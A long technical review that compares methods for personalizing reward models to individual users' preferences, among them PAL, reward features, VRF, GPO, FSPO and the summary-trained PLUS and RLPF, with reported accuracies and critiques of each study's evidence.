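PAL's best-known result also uses artificial preferences. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of TL;DR in which most users always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten choices from each new user, PAL was 91.6% accurate for these users, compared with 55.3% for an earlier personalized method that treats all new users alike. The number of prototypes matched the number of groups, and the groups differed on one visible property. PAL also beat an earlier shared model on real choices between AI-generated images, but Chen and colleagues note that it did so even with a single prototype, which gives every user the same reward function.

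### Reward features against examples in a prompt

Barreto and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between fitted weights and in-context examples. They defined 13 measurable properties of a reply, including its length, its share of adverbs, its share of vowels, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each property, so there are 8,192 possible users. The reward model was not given the 13 properties and learned its own features from the choices of 60 training users. The researchers then tested it on 500 new users, with ten choices from each.

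| Method | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 62.6% |
| Shared model with a new final layer per user | 62.9% |
| Small non-linear network, 3 layers | 55.4% |
| Small non-linear network, 5 layers | 52.4% |
| Reward features, K = 32 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | about 50% |

The second row is meant to test whether the reward functions must be learned from data that identify the user. Fitting each user's weights on the features of an ordinary shared model gained almost nothing, and Barreto and colleagues conclude that such features miss the differences between people. But this required fitting 1,024 weights from ten choices, compared with 32 for reward features, so the number of weights may explain part of the failure.

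The language models received the ten ranked examples followed by the new pair. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes any bias towards the first reply. Neither model did better than guessing. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models did not use the examples and instead applied their default standard for a good reply, which has little to do with adverbs or vowels.

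They checked this with a simulated user who always chose the reply that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, while GPT-4o scored 63.9% with ten. With 985 test pairs, the margin of error is about ±3 points, so the examples made no measurable difference. This supports the claim that the models use their own standard, but it is weaker evidence that they can't learn from examples, because a judge that already looks for helpfulness has less to learn from this user.

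The prompt is a bigger problem. It told the models to judge quality impartially and as objectively as possible, and it described the examples as earlier ratings that would help them understand the task. It did not mention that one person gave all the ratings or that the task was to predict that person's next choice, so a model that ignored the examples was arguably following its instructions.

The reward model had also trained on about 60,000 prompts with labels from users of the same kind, whereas the language models, which date from 2024, had only the ten examples. Few people choose replies by their share of vowels, and a language model may be much better at recognizing a taste for humour or bluntness. The experiment shows that trained weights beat a generic judging prompt on hidden statistical preferences, but it doesn't settle whether in-context examples work for ordinary preferences.

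Fitting a user's weights also requires a minimum amount of data. With five choices per user, reward features scored 58.9%, below the shared model's 62.6%. On the UltraFeedback data that Poddar and colleagues built with four user types, reward features scored 61.6%, nearly the same as VPL's published 61.5%.

### Representing uncertainty about the weights

Fitting produces one set of weights for each user, whether the user has made four choices or four hundred. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (April 2026) combines shared reward functions with an encoder like VPL's. Its method, VRF, replaces the fitting step with a calculation.

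1. An encoder turns each context comparison into a bell curve, with a mean and a variance for each of 64 entries.
2. Multiplying the curves together gives one curve for the user, in which more certain comparisons count for more. Two comparisons with means 0 and 3 and variances 1 and 2 combine to a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.67.
3. Each shared reward function has a learned bell curve of its own. The closer the user's curve lies to it, the more weight that function gets. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.
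4. The model shrinks its prediction towards 50% when the functions that matter to the user disagree about a pair.

The last step computes the predicted probability as σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)), where μ is the weighted average of the functions' score gaps and s² is their weighted variance. If two equally weighted functions both give a gap of 1, the prediction is 73%. If they give 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the prediction drops to 65%. This adjustment toward 50% never changes which reply is predicted to win, so it can affect accuracy only by changing what the model learns in training.

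The VRF researchers retrained the earlier methods on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and tested them on unseen users:

| Method | PersonalLLM, very diverse users | TL;DR, 150 choices per seen user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

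LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM has disappeared. It also scores below the shared model on PersonalLLM, where the simulated users satisfy LoRe's assumptions. PReF did even worse there, with 94.4% for seen users but only 81.1% for unseen ones. Evidently, reward functions that work well with weights learned from 45 choices can work badly with weights fitted to nine.

On PRISM, VRF's lead over its best competitor was largest when each user supplied a single comparison, where it beat PAL by 1.9 points. This is plausible because one choice gives very little information about K separate weights, but VRF's encoder has learned from hundreds of other users which weights usually go with such a choice. With all the available choices, VRF beats the shared model by 1.4 points. There are roughly 5,700 test pairs, so the margin of error on a single accuracy is about ±1.3 points, and the gain is probably real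 but small.

VRF's accuracy for unseen PRISM users fell below the shared model's when either of two parts was removed. It was 58.1% without the shrinkage in training and 58.2% without the term that keeps the functions' curves apart.

The model's probabilities improved more than its accuracy. On PRISM, its confidence differed from how often it was right by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. The researchers did not report this measure for LoRe or PReF, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from representing uncertainty about the user.

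*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) also infers a distribution over weights from a person's choices, but uses reward functions that developers chose in advance. It fine-tunes one chatbot for each function and blends the chatbots in proportion to the average inferred weights.

### Tastes that the shared functions cannot express

All of these methods assume that a few shared reward functions can describe everyone's preferences. Suppose the functions measure only brevity and sourcing, and a new user cares only about humour. If funny replies are no shorter or better sourced than others, the best weights will predict 50% of the user's choices correctly, and more choices would not help. With few choices the result can be worse, because the funnier replies may happen to be shorter, and the fitted weights will then favour brevity.

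When the shared functions can express only part of a user's taste, accuracy falls gradually as the missing part grows. Each taste can be treated as a direction in the space of reply qualities, where θ is the angle between the user's taste and the nearest one the functions can express. If replies differ equally in all directions and the user never makes a mistake, the best possible accuracy is 1 − θ/180°. For example, a user who cares equally about brevity and humour is 45° away if the functions can express only one of them, so the model can be right at most 75% of the time.

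Requiring non-negative weights further limits the tastes the model can represent. The second user in the running example, who always makes the opposite choice, has the weights (−2, −1). With the same two functions, the closest weights LoRe's rule allows are (0, 1), which are 117° away and predict this user's choices correctly 35% of the time. Training could add functions that reward length or missing sources, but only if enough training users have those tastes. In simulations by Eldagla and colleagues, a single function with non-negative weights was right 51% of the time, compared with 89% when weights could be negative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to people whose tastes can't be expressed as a mixture of its prototypes.

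Most of the experiments don't test this, because they draw unseen users from the same population as seen ones. Barreto and colleagues came closer by treating existing reward models as users, training on all but one and adapting to the last with 50 choices. Reward features matched or beat the shared model in most cases. But the held-out reward models had learned from human preferences much like the others had, so the learned functions could probably come close to expressing their tastes. PReF's volunteers are a better test in this respect, because nobody like them contributed to the functions.

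A model may also fail to show that a user does not fit it. VRF's weights always sum to one, so every user gets some mixture of its functions. The variance of the combined curve depends only on the variances of the individual comparisons, not on how far apart their means are. So two comparisons that point in opposite directions produce the same variance as two that agree, unless the encoder gave them higher variances. A more reliable check is to hold back some of the user's choices and test whether the fitted weights predict them better than a shared model does.

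Training on more people makes gaps less likely. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a model's average penalty on the training data and its average penalty across the population. The bound falls towards zero as people are added, but more judgments from the same people lower it only to a fixed floor. For a fixed number of judgments, it is lowest when each comes from a different person. PReF's factorization instead needs many people to judge the same pairs, so the best dataset depends on how developers plan to learn the functions.

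Developers can also add functions, but each one adds another weight to fit for every new user. With 40 answers per user, PReF gained little from using more than six functions on its simulated version of PRISM. VRF did best with 8 functions on PersonalLLM and TL;DR and 12 on PRISM, and its accuracy declined slightly with more. Training also favours functions that help predict many people's choices, so even a large set of functions can fail to capture a rare taste.

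## Past choices placed directly in the model's context

VPL and low-rank reward models turn a user's choices into numbers before scoring any replies. Developers can instead keep the choices in the model's context, so that the model uses them directly each time it compares two replies. They can do this in three ways.

The simplest method puts the user's past comparisons and the new pair in the prompt of an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that isn't trained for the task. Developers can also train a reward model on inputs that include a user's comparisons, so that it learns to use them, as in Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO). Group Preference Optimization (GPO) instead gives a separate, much smaller network an embedding of each comparison, without the text. All three methods adapt to a new user by changing only the input.

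### A prompt with four choices

For the user in the running example, the prompt for an LLM judge might look like this, with the full text of each reply in place of the brackets:

> One person made the four choices below. Predict which reply the same person will prefer for the new question.
>
> 1. How do I descale a kettle? A: [40 words, no source]. B: [90 words, no source]. Preferred: A.
> 2. How much sleep do adults need? A: [90 words, no source]. B: [40 words, one source]. Preferred: B.
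> 3. Can I deduct a home office from my taxes? A: [40 words, one source]. B: [40 words, no source]. Preferred: A.
> 4. Is running bad for the knees? A: [90 words, one source]. B: [40 words, no source]. Preferred: B.
>
> New question: When is my tax return due? A: [40 words, no source]. B: [90 words, one source].

The real prompt doesn't contain the words "brevity" or "sources", so the model has to infer that length and sourcing explain the choices, although the replies also differ in wording, tone and content. It has to infer from choice 4 alone that brevity matters more to the user than a source. It also has to assume that a preference shown in choices about kettles and knees applies to taxes, and estimate how much confidence four choices justify. A trained reward model can learn from other users which differences usually matter, but an untrained judge has only general knowledge of people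 to draw on.

The first line of the prompt matters too, since Barreto and colleagues did not say in theirs that one person had made all the choices.

### What examples add for an untrained judge

Ryan and colleagues tested judges with and without a user's past choices on PersonalRewardBench, using three sizes of Llama 3 model:

| Model size | Arena, no examples | Arena, with examples | PRISM, no examples | PRISM, with examples |
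|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 54.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| 8B | 53.7% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| 70B | 56.7% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 57.8% |

The smallest model gained nothing, and the largest gained 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The PRISM gain is well outside the margin of error, but the Arena gain is less certain because that test set is much smaller.

A later experiment suggests the gain is less reliable. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave the same 70B model one, three or five of the user's most similar past interactions. On Arena it scored 59.3%, 63.1% and 64.1%, compared with 64.2% with no information about the user. On PRISM, all three results were within about half a point of the 55.9% it scored without examples. The model's Arena score without examples differs by 7.5 points between this paper and that of Ryan and colleagues, which is more than the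 examples added in either. The two teams probably used the same test pairs, because Zhang and colleagues reprint Ryan and colleagues' GPO results, so the wording of a generic judging prompt may matter more than the user's choices.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested whether it matters whose choices a model is given. They asked trained annotators to judge 100 pairs of replies each for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. They then gave four language models up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments. Using the annotator's own judgments instead of other people's raised accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The models had therefore learned something about the person as well as the task.

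The judge's average accuracy was only about 50%, where guessing gives 33%, and it did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent answer. On pairs where the annotator disagreed with the majority, its accuracy was about 36%.

He and colleagues also recorded annotators explaining their choices aloud. Adding these explanations to the examples raised average accuracy in preference attribution from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. However, chatbot users rarely explain their choices.

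### GPO: a small network that learns to read examples

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) starts from opinion surveys rather than chatbot replies. A "group" can be a country, a demographic category or a single person. Each data point is a pair (x, y), where x is a language model's embedding of a question together with one possible answer, and y is the share of the group that chose that answer. Training leaves the language model fixed and updates only a small transformer that works on these pairs.

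Each training step picks a group at random and splits its n data points into m context points, whose y values the network receives, and n − m targets, whose y values it must predict. The value of m is random as well, so the network learns to work with both short and long contexts. Training maximizes

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)), summed over the targets i = m + 1, …, n,

averaged over groups and splits. Because every step poses a small prediction problem about a different group, the network learns a general procedure for getting from a few answers to the rest. Researchers call this meta-learning.

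Transformers normally receive the position of each item in their input. Zhao and colleagues remove these positions and merge each x with its y into a single item, so the order of the context points cannot affect the prediction. Each target can attend to the context points but not to other targets.

In GPO, unlike VPL, the new reply attends directly to the past choices, so a question about taxes can draw on different choices from a question about knees. GPO still loses information before this step, because it averages the embeddings of all the words in a question and answer into one vector.

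The original tests of GPO used 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, with Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B as the language models, both long out of date. GPO received 15 or 20 context examples from groups absent from training. Its predicted answer distributions scored higher on similarity to the real ones than the next best method's, by 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. Zhao and colleagues also tested individuals, with 100 people from each of 15 surveys. GPO used 12 of each person's answers to predict the other 18, and was more accurate than its competitors on all 15 surveys.

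Putting the same examples into the prompt of a language model that had not been fine-tuned made its predictions worse than giving it no examples. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had never encountered text in that format. When they fine-tuned the model to use such examples, it became the closest competitor to GPO overall, although on the country data training took about 4.7 times as long as for GPO. So the examples contained usable information, but these models needed training to use it.

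Survey answers are short and everyone answers the same questions, so predicting them is much easier than predicting which of two long replies a person will prefer. On real users' comparisons, Ryan and colleagues measured GPO's accuracy at 54–58% on Arena and 55–56% on PRISM. The PRISM result is one to four points better than that of the untrained judges without examples. But GPO had also trained on other PRISM users, so it may have learned what people in general like rather than what each person likes.

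### FSPO: learning from synthetic users

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, train the language model itself to use a handful of comparisons. The model also serves as its own reward model. Let p(y) be the probability it gives to reply y when its input contains the user's comparisons and the new question, and let p₀(y) be the same probability before this stage of training. The reply's score is

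s(y) = β · log(p(y) / p₀(y)),

so a reply scores highly if training has made it more probable for this user. In each training step, the researchers sample a user, put a random selection of that user's comparisons in the input, and take another of the user's comparisons as the target. The penalty is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)).

The penalty is zero when the chosen reply's score exceeds the rejected reply's by exactly ½. Unlike the Bradley–Terry penalty, it rises when the gap is larger than ½ as well as when it is smaller.

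This kind of training needs many users and many choices from each, but public data from real people offer few of either. Singh and colleagues therefore used language models to invent users. For their main test they wrote 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location, and had GPT-4o choose between replies as each persona would.

Early personas were too vague to produce consistent choices. If a persona omitted diet, GPT-4o might prefer vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. To fix this, whenever a persona left a choice open, GPT-4o picked a reply at random and added a detail to the persona that would produce the same choice next time. This reduced the average uncertainty of its choices from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin flip is 0.69. The researchers also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because a model can only apply what it learns from one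 user to another if their tastes overlap. These simulated users are probably much more consistent than real people.

The trained model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, then wrote replies for new synthetic users. GPT-4o received each user's persona and picked between these replies and those of the original model:

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
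| VPL | 67.3% |
| Preference training that ignores the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9% |

The most informative comparison is with the third row. That model was trained on everyone's choices, with no information about the individual, and won 72.4% of the time. FSPO did no better with four examples (72.1%), but with eight its win rate was about ten points higher than that model's. Having FSPO turn the examples into a written description before replying added almost eight points more, which suggests that it had not been making full use of the raw comparisons.

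Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people online. Each person chose between replies to nine questions, and the model used those choices to write replies to 11 others. People preferred FSPO's replies to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate replies from the synthetic data 72.3% of the time. The researchers matched the competing replies on length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so those features are unlikely to explain the preference. The margin of error on the 68.2% figure would be about ±4 points even if every participant judged all 11 questions against the original model, but FSPO's lead over 50% is much larger than that.

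But participants in the study did not see replies from the model whose preference training ignored the user. That model was the most important comparison in the simulation, where it had beaten the original model 72.4% of the time. Participants also saw no replies based on another person's choices so, as with PReF's volunteers, it is unclear how much the participants' own nine choices contributed.

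Singh and colleagues also report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a model that ignored the user. The FSPO figure is about 20 points above nearly every other result on PRISM. Overlap between the context and the test may explain the gap, since several PRISM comparisons can come from the same set of ratings. If the context shows that someone preferred A to B and B to C, a model can predict that they preferred A to C without having learned anything about their taste. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by taking past and test comparisons from different conversations, but Singh and colleagues do not describe such a separation. Their figure is weak evidence for FSPO until someone reproduces it with that separation in place.

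### What a summary can lose

The main argument for raw examples is that they keep everything. A summarizer might accurately reduce the four choices above to "likes short, well-sourced replies" but leave out what choice 4 revealed, which the model needs for the question about tax returns. Using raw examples also avoids errors that a summarizer would introduce and carry into later predictions.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) found large losses of this kind with current models. Their benchmark simulates six months of conversations between a user and an assistant, averaging about 163,000 tokens (word fragments). Some of the user's preferences change after an event such as a promotion, and the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference. The model must then choose which of five replies suits the user now. On 200 questions, Gemini 4 scored 58.0% when it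 read the relevant conversations and 42.0% when it answered from its own notes on them, although its instructions were to record changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 27.0% to 21.5%, but with so few questions this difference could be due to chance.

Condensing the history works better for other tasks. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), which predicts how persuasive a person will find a text, reports that raw history did substantially worse than a profile written from selected records. In *APeB* (2026), where models choose among candidate items for a user, replacing the raw history with a list of extracted preferences raised accuracy by one to two points for two models and left GPT-5.2 unchanged. With 500 test sessions, even the larger gains are within the margin of error. Condensing seems to help most when the history contains a lot of irrelevant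 material and the summarizer knows what the task will be. A summary written before the question arrives can't rely on knowing the task.

### When the history gets long

Comparisons take up a lot of space because each contains two full replies. Replies in FSPO's human study were typically 250 words long, so eight comparisons of that kind would take about 4,000 words, not counting the new question. Current models can accept far more than that, so the limits are now cost and how well the models use the text.

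Adding more of a user's history often stops helping early on. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model improved quickly with the first few items of a user's history, then levelled off, with small drops as less relevant items were added. *APeB* found no gain from increasing the history from 60 to 240 records. In *LUCid* (2026), which tests whether models use personal details from earlier conversations, accuracy fell from 74.4% with only the relevant history to 60.3% with a few irrelevant conversations added.

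Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main *HorizonBench* test, answered 52.8% of questions correctly with the full history, compared with 20% for guessing. The questions are unusually hard because *HorizonBench* includes only those that five models got wrong without the history. The length of the history was not the main obstacle for newer models. On the 200 questions above, Gemini 4 scored 63.5% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%, slightly more than with the relevant conversations alone. Adding one sentence that stated the changed preference raised their scores by 11 and 22 points. Both models could use a stated preference but often failed to infer one from the evidence in their context. An LLM judge faces the same difficulty with comparisons, where nobody states the preference.

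### Choosing which examples to show

One way to shorten the input is to retrieve only the past choices that resemble the new question, but similarity usually means similarity of topic. For the question about tax returns, a search would find choice 3, which is also about taxes. The two replies in choice 3 were equally long and the user picked the one with a source, which suggests that the user would prefer the longer, sourced reply to the new question. The search would miss the choice about knees, which is the one that settles which reply the user would prefer.

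*HorizonBench* shows this in practice. Li, Paranjape and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages selected by shared keywords, embedding similarity or recency. All five models did worse with every method, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43% on questions about changed preferences. Keyword search can miss the conversation that changed a preference because, for example, a message about a promotion shares few words with a question about how to give advice. It found that conversation for 18.5% of questions, while picking at random would have found it for 22.1%.

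A trained model may not need a search to select records from a user's history. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that learns how much attention to give each record. It worked best with the whole history, and keeping only the 10 to 50 best keyword matches lowered its scores on both tasks tested.

Ryan and colleagues select examples by whether they help the judge predict the user's choices, rather than by topic. They have the judge predict some of the user's past choices and explain its reasoning, and keep the cases it gets right as candidate examples. They do this ten times with different random subsets, then use the set of examples that gives the highest accuracy on the user's other choices. This avoids the topic problem, but most users have too few choices for a reliable check. Half of the Arena users have seven comparisons or fewer. If three of those are used for the check, a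 judge given useless examples has a one-in-eight chance of predicting all three correctly. With ten independent sets of useless examples, there is a 74% chance that this happens for at least one set.

The order of the examples can matter almost as much as which ones the model receives. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on general tasks such as classifying news and solving maths problems, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering the same examples changed accuracy by a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.3 points for switching to different examples. For GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the test, order mattered slightly more. These effects are as large as many of the gains researchers attribute to personalization.

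It is unclear whether more examples reduce the problem. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that as examples are added, order continues to matter little on classification tasks but matters increasingly on reasoning tasks. Predicting a preference has elements of both. Developers can search for a good order, but the search in *Order Matters* needed about 250 labelled examples to work reliably, and the best order for one dataset was no better than average on another. Developers can also average the predictions over several orders, which takes several times the computation. GPO avoids the problem by design, but it then treats a choice made yesterday the same as one made a year ago.

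## PLUS: written summaries trained to reduce the reward model's errors

A summary is much shorter than the raw comparisons, but the model that writes it has to decide what to keep before it sees the next question. An ordinary language model has little basis for that decision. From the running example's choices about kettles, sleep, taxes and knees, it might conclude that the user asks practical questions about home and health, which is true but doesn't help predict the next choice.

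*Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (Nam, Wan et al., 2025; an early version of their paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference) trains a model to make this decision. Its method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), rewards a summary when it helps a reward model predict another of the user's choices.

### Training two models together

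PLUS uses one language model as the summarizer and another as the reward model. In the main experiments the summarizer has 3 billion parameters and the reward model has 0.5 or 3 billion. A training step works like this:

1. The summarizer receives two to four of a user's comparisons and writes a summary z. Its instructions set a limit of 50 words, or 100 for PRISM, and on chatbot data they tell it to ignore the topics of particular conversations.
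2. The reward model receives the summary with a different prompt and two replies, and scores both replies.
3. The summarizer earns a reward that depends on the probability the reward model gave to the user's actual choice.
4. Reinforcement learning makes summaries that earned more than expected more probable, and the others less probable.
5. The reward model also learns from the comparison, so that it gets better at using the summaries.

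The reward model minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, with text where VPL has a vector:

−log σ(r(x, chosen | z) − r(x, rejected | z)).

The summarizer maximizes the same quantity with the sign reversed, averaged over the summaries it writes:

R(z) = log σ(r(x, chosen | z) − r(x, rejected | z)).

The reward is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction, −0.69 for a coin flip, and lower still for a wrong prediction. Suppose the user in the running example has to choose between a brief reply without a source and a longer reply with one, and picks the brief one. Three summaries might earn the following rewards:

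| Summary | Lead of the brief reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks practical questions about home and health | 0 | −0.69 |
| Likes replies with sources | −1 | −1.31 |
| Likes short replies, even at the cost of a source | 1 | −0.31 |

The second summary is accurate but gets the lowest reward because it leaves out what matters for this pair. Over many pairs, the summarizer learns which kinds of detail tend to reduce the reward model's errors.

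VPL can adjust its encoder directly because a small change in a vector produces a small change in the score. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so PLUS trains its summarizer with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that needs only the reward for each summary and limits how much each step changes the model. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the summarizer drifts from the original language model. A weak penalty worked better on Pets and PRISM.

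Neither objective requires a summary to be true. If the summarizer described everyone who values honesty as "formal", the reward model could learn that "formal" meant valuing honesty and predict those users' choices well. The drift penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

### RLPF: the same idea with a fixed predictor

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, had already trained summaries in a similar way at Google DeepMind, for recommendations instead of chatbot replies. Their summarizer receives a list of 50 films, products or places that a person has rated. A second language model, which stays fixed, uses the summary to pick the person's next item from four options. The reward is

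1 if the prediction is correct, otherwise 0, plus w · min(C, β(L − l)),

where l is the summary's length, L is a target length and C caps the bonus for being short.

Predictions from the trained summaries were 12.4% better on average than those from the full list, and the input was about a quarter as long. They were also 22% better than predictions from summaries trained to get high ratings from a language model for coherence, accuracy and coverage, so training for those qualities evidently isn't the best way to improve predictions.

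The summaries also helped with other tasks. A summarizer trained on books raised the accuracy of predictions about CDs from 39.7% to 57.3%, although one trained on films made predictions of people's ages slightly worse. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger model to predict the next item directly. It reached 94% accuracy on that task but scored zero on the others.

Keeping the predictor fixed prevents the summarizer from developing a private code, since its summaries have to make sense to a model that never trained with it. But a fixed predictor can't learn to use the summaries better. That may not matter for films, which language models know a lot about, but judging which of two similar replies is more honest is harder. PLUS therefore trains both the summarizer and the predictor.

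### Vectors, examples and summaries on the same data

Nam and colleagues compared all three ways of representing a user. In their in-context baseline, the reward model trains with the raw comparisons in its input, so it has a chance to learn how to use them. These results are averages over three training runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter reward model:

| Method | Pets | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
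|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| VPL | 100% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| In-context examples | 100% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Untrained summary | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| True preference stated in words | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% |

On P2, where users value either helpfulness or honesty, PLUS was 9.5 points more accurate than the next best method and matched the model that received the true preference. With 2,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so PLUS's lead on this data is larger than sampling error would explain. The other methods' accuracies are too close to rank.

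PLUS also did better than the other methods on P4, which has four types of user, but it closed only half the accuracy gap between the shared model and a model given the user's true preference. With larger, 3-billion-parameter reward models, giving the model the true preference raised accuracy to 73–74%, while PLUS stayed below 63%. These models could use a correct description, so the summaries probably often failed to provide one.

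Two to four choices may be too few to identify which of four types a user belongs to. If two types agree on two-thirds of pairs, three choices will fail to distinguish them 30% of the time, even if the summarizer interprets every choice correctly.

In the abstract of the ICLR version, Nam and colleagues report an improvement of 11–77% over the shared model, which is hard to match to these results. The smallest relative gain on UltraFeedback is about 11%, or 6.2 points, but PLUS gained 55.6 points on Pets, a relative gain of 126%, and neither figure matches the 77%. The Pets gain is not very informative, because the shared model can only guess when dog and cat lovers are equally common, and VPL and in-context examples solve the task completely.

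VPL scored 58.4% on P2, far below the 74.8% that its creators reported. They gave it two to eight answers to questions from a small fixed pool, whereas here it received two to four comparisons from conversations that differed between training and test. An encoder can learn what each answer to a fixed pool of questions reveals about a user, but that does not help with new questions.

### Is the result on two user types too good?

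Surprisingly, PLUS did as well on P2 as a model that received the true preference. That model was right 69% of the time, and in the other cases it misjudged which reply this type of user would prefer. A model of similar ability that infers the user's type from their choices should make similar mistakes.

In the simplest case, the two types disagree on every pair. Going by the majority of three past choices would then identify the user's type 77% of the time, and predictions based on that type would be right 60% of the time. Giving more weight to the clearer choices could raise this accuracy to about 65% at most. PLUS reached 69.4%, and the lower end of its 95% interval across training runs is 66.6%, so either the summarizer is better at judging replies than the reward model, or the context contains some other clue to the user's type.

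Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, got a very different result when they ran PLUS themselves. They used the original code and the same 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, again averaging three runs:

| Method | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| In-context examples | 53.3% | 60.5% |
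| Wang and colleagues' method | 75.4% | 64.0% |

PLUS beat the shared model by only 1.9 points on P2, compared with 11.3 in the original, and in-context examples did slightly better than PLUS. The two versions of the dataset must differ, since the shared model scored 58% on one and 50% on the other. But the 50% score suggests that users disagreed on nearly every pair, which should have given PLUS more room to improve.

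The choices also contained enough information to do much better. Wang and colleagues' method, which turns each comparison into a small temporary change to the reward model's weights, was right three-quarters of the time on P2. They had more reason to tune their own method than PLUS, and reinforcement learning is often sensitive to its settings, so their result doesn't prove that PLUS fails, but it does mean that the ten-point lead on P2 rests on one team's experiments.

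The PLUS paper also found a problem with in-context reward models. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a user's past comparisons turns the user into one with the opposite preferences, yet it changed only 14% of the model's initially correct predictions. Adding the comparisons had raised accuracy on the P2 training data from 48% to 97%, so the model was clearly using them, but perhaps mostly to recognize questions it had seen in training.

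This might explain why in-context examples did so badly in both teams' tests. A summary such as "prefers honest replies" states the direction of the preference, so the reward model doesn't have to match labels to long replies. But the summarizer still has to match them when it writes the summary, and it could make the same mistake.

### Preferences about new animals

The best evidence that PLUS learns something general comes from a second version of Pets. Nam and colleagues trained the models on users who prefer cats or dogs, then tested them on users who prefer birds or rabbits. The new users' context comparisons were also about birds and rabbits.

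| Method | Accuracy on new animals |
|---|---|
| VPL | 44.8% |
| In-context examples | 72.5% |
| Untrained summary | 85.8% |
| PLUS | 93.7% |

VPL did no better than guessing, as expected, because its encoder had learned only to separate cat lovers from dog lovers. A written summary can state directly that a user prefers rabbits.

The untrained summaries also worked well, so most of the advantage over VPL comes from using text. It is less clear that training the summarizer helped. PLUS scored 7.8 points higher than the untrained summaries, but each method's 95% interval is about ±10 points because there were only three training runs.

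Example summaries show what training changes. For a user who likes cats, the trained summarizer wrote that the user wants information about "cat behavior and properties", excluding dogs. The untrained one sometimes wrote that a user prefers short factual statements, or likes playful and affectionate pets. These descriptions fit the chosen replies but miss why the user chose them, which is the attribution problem again. On the original version of Pets, though, such failures were rare enough for untrained summaries to reach 96.2%.

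### Which part of the training matters?

Nam and colleagues also trained only one of the two models at a time, or replaced the summarizer with GPT-4o, which was much larger than the models they trained but is now well out of date:

| Summarizer | Reward model | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, trained | 3B, fixed | 42.2% | 53.5% |
| 3B, fixed | 3B, trained | 59.7% | 58.8% |
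| GPT-4o, fixed | 3B, trained | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| 3B, trained | 3B, trained | 69.9% | 62.5% |

On P2, GPT-4o's summaries were no better than those of the small untrained summarizer, and joint training beat both by about ten points. A more capable summarizer evidently doesn't identify which of the many differences between replies will matter for later choices. On P4, joint training beat GPT-4o by only 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error, so the case for training the summarizer depends heavily on P2.

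A fixed predictor can train a summarizer, despite the results in the first row. The fixed reward models there did worse than the shared model, so they probably had little or no training on this data and gave the summarizer almost no useful signal. RLPF's fixed predictor was a capable general-purpose model. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) has since used one to train AlignXplore+, a summarizer with 8 billion parameters. The summarizer's reward is the probability that a fixed language model gives to the user's actual choice.

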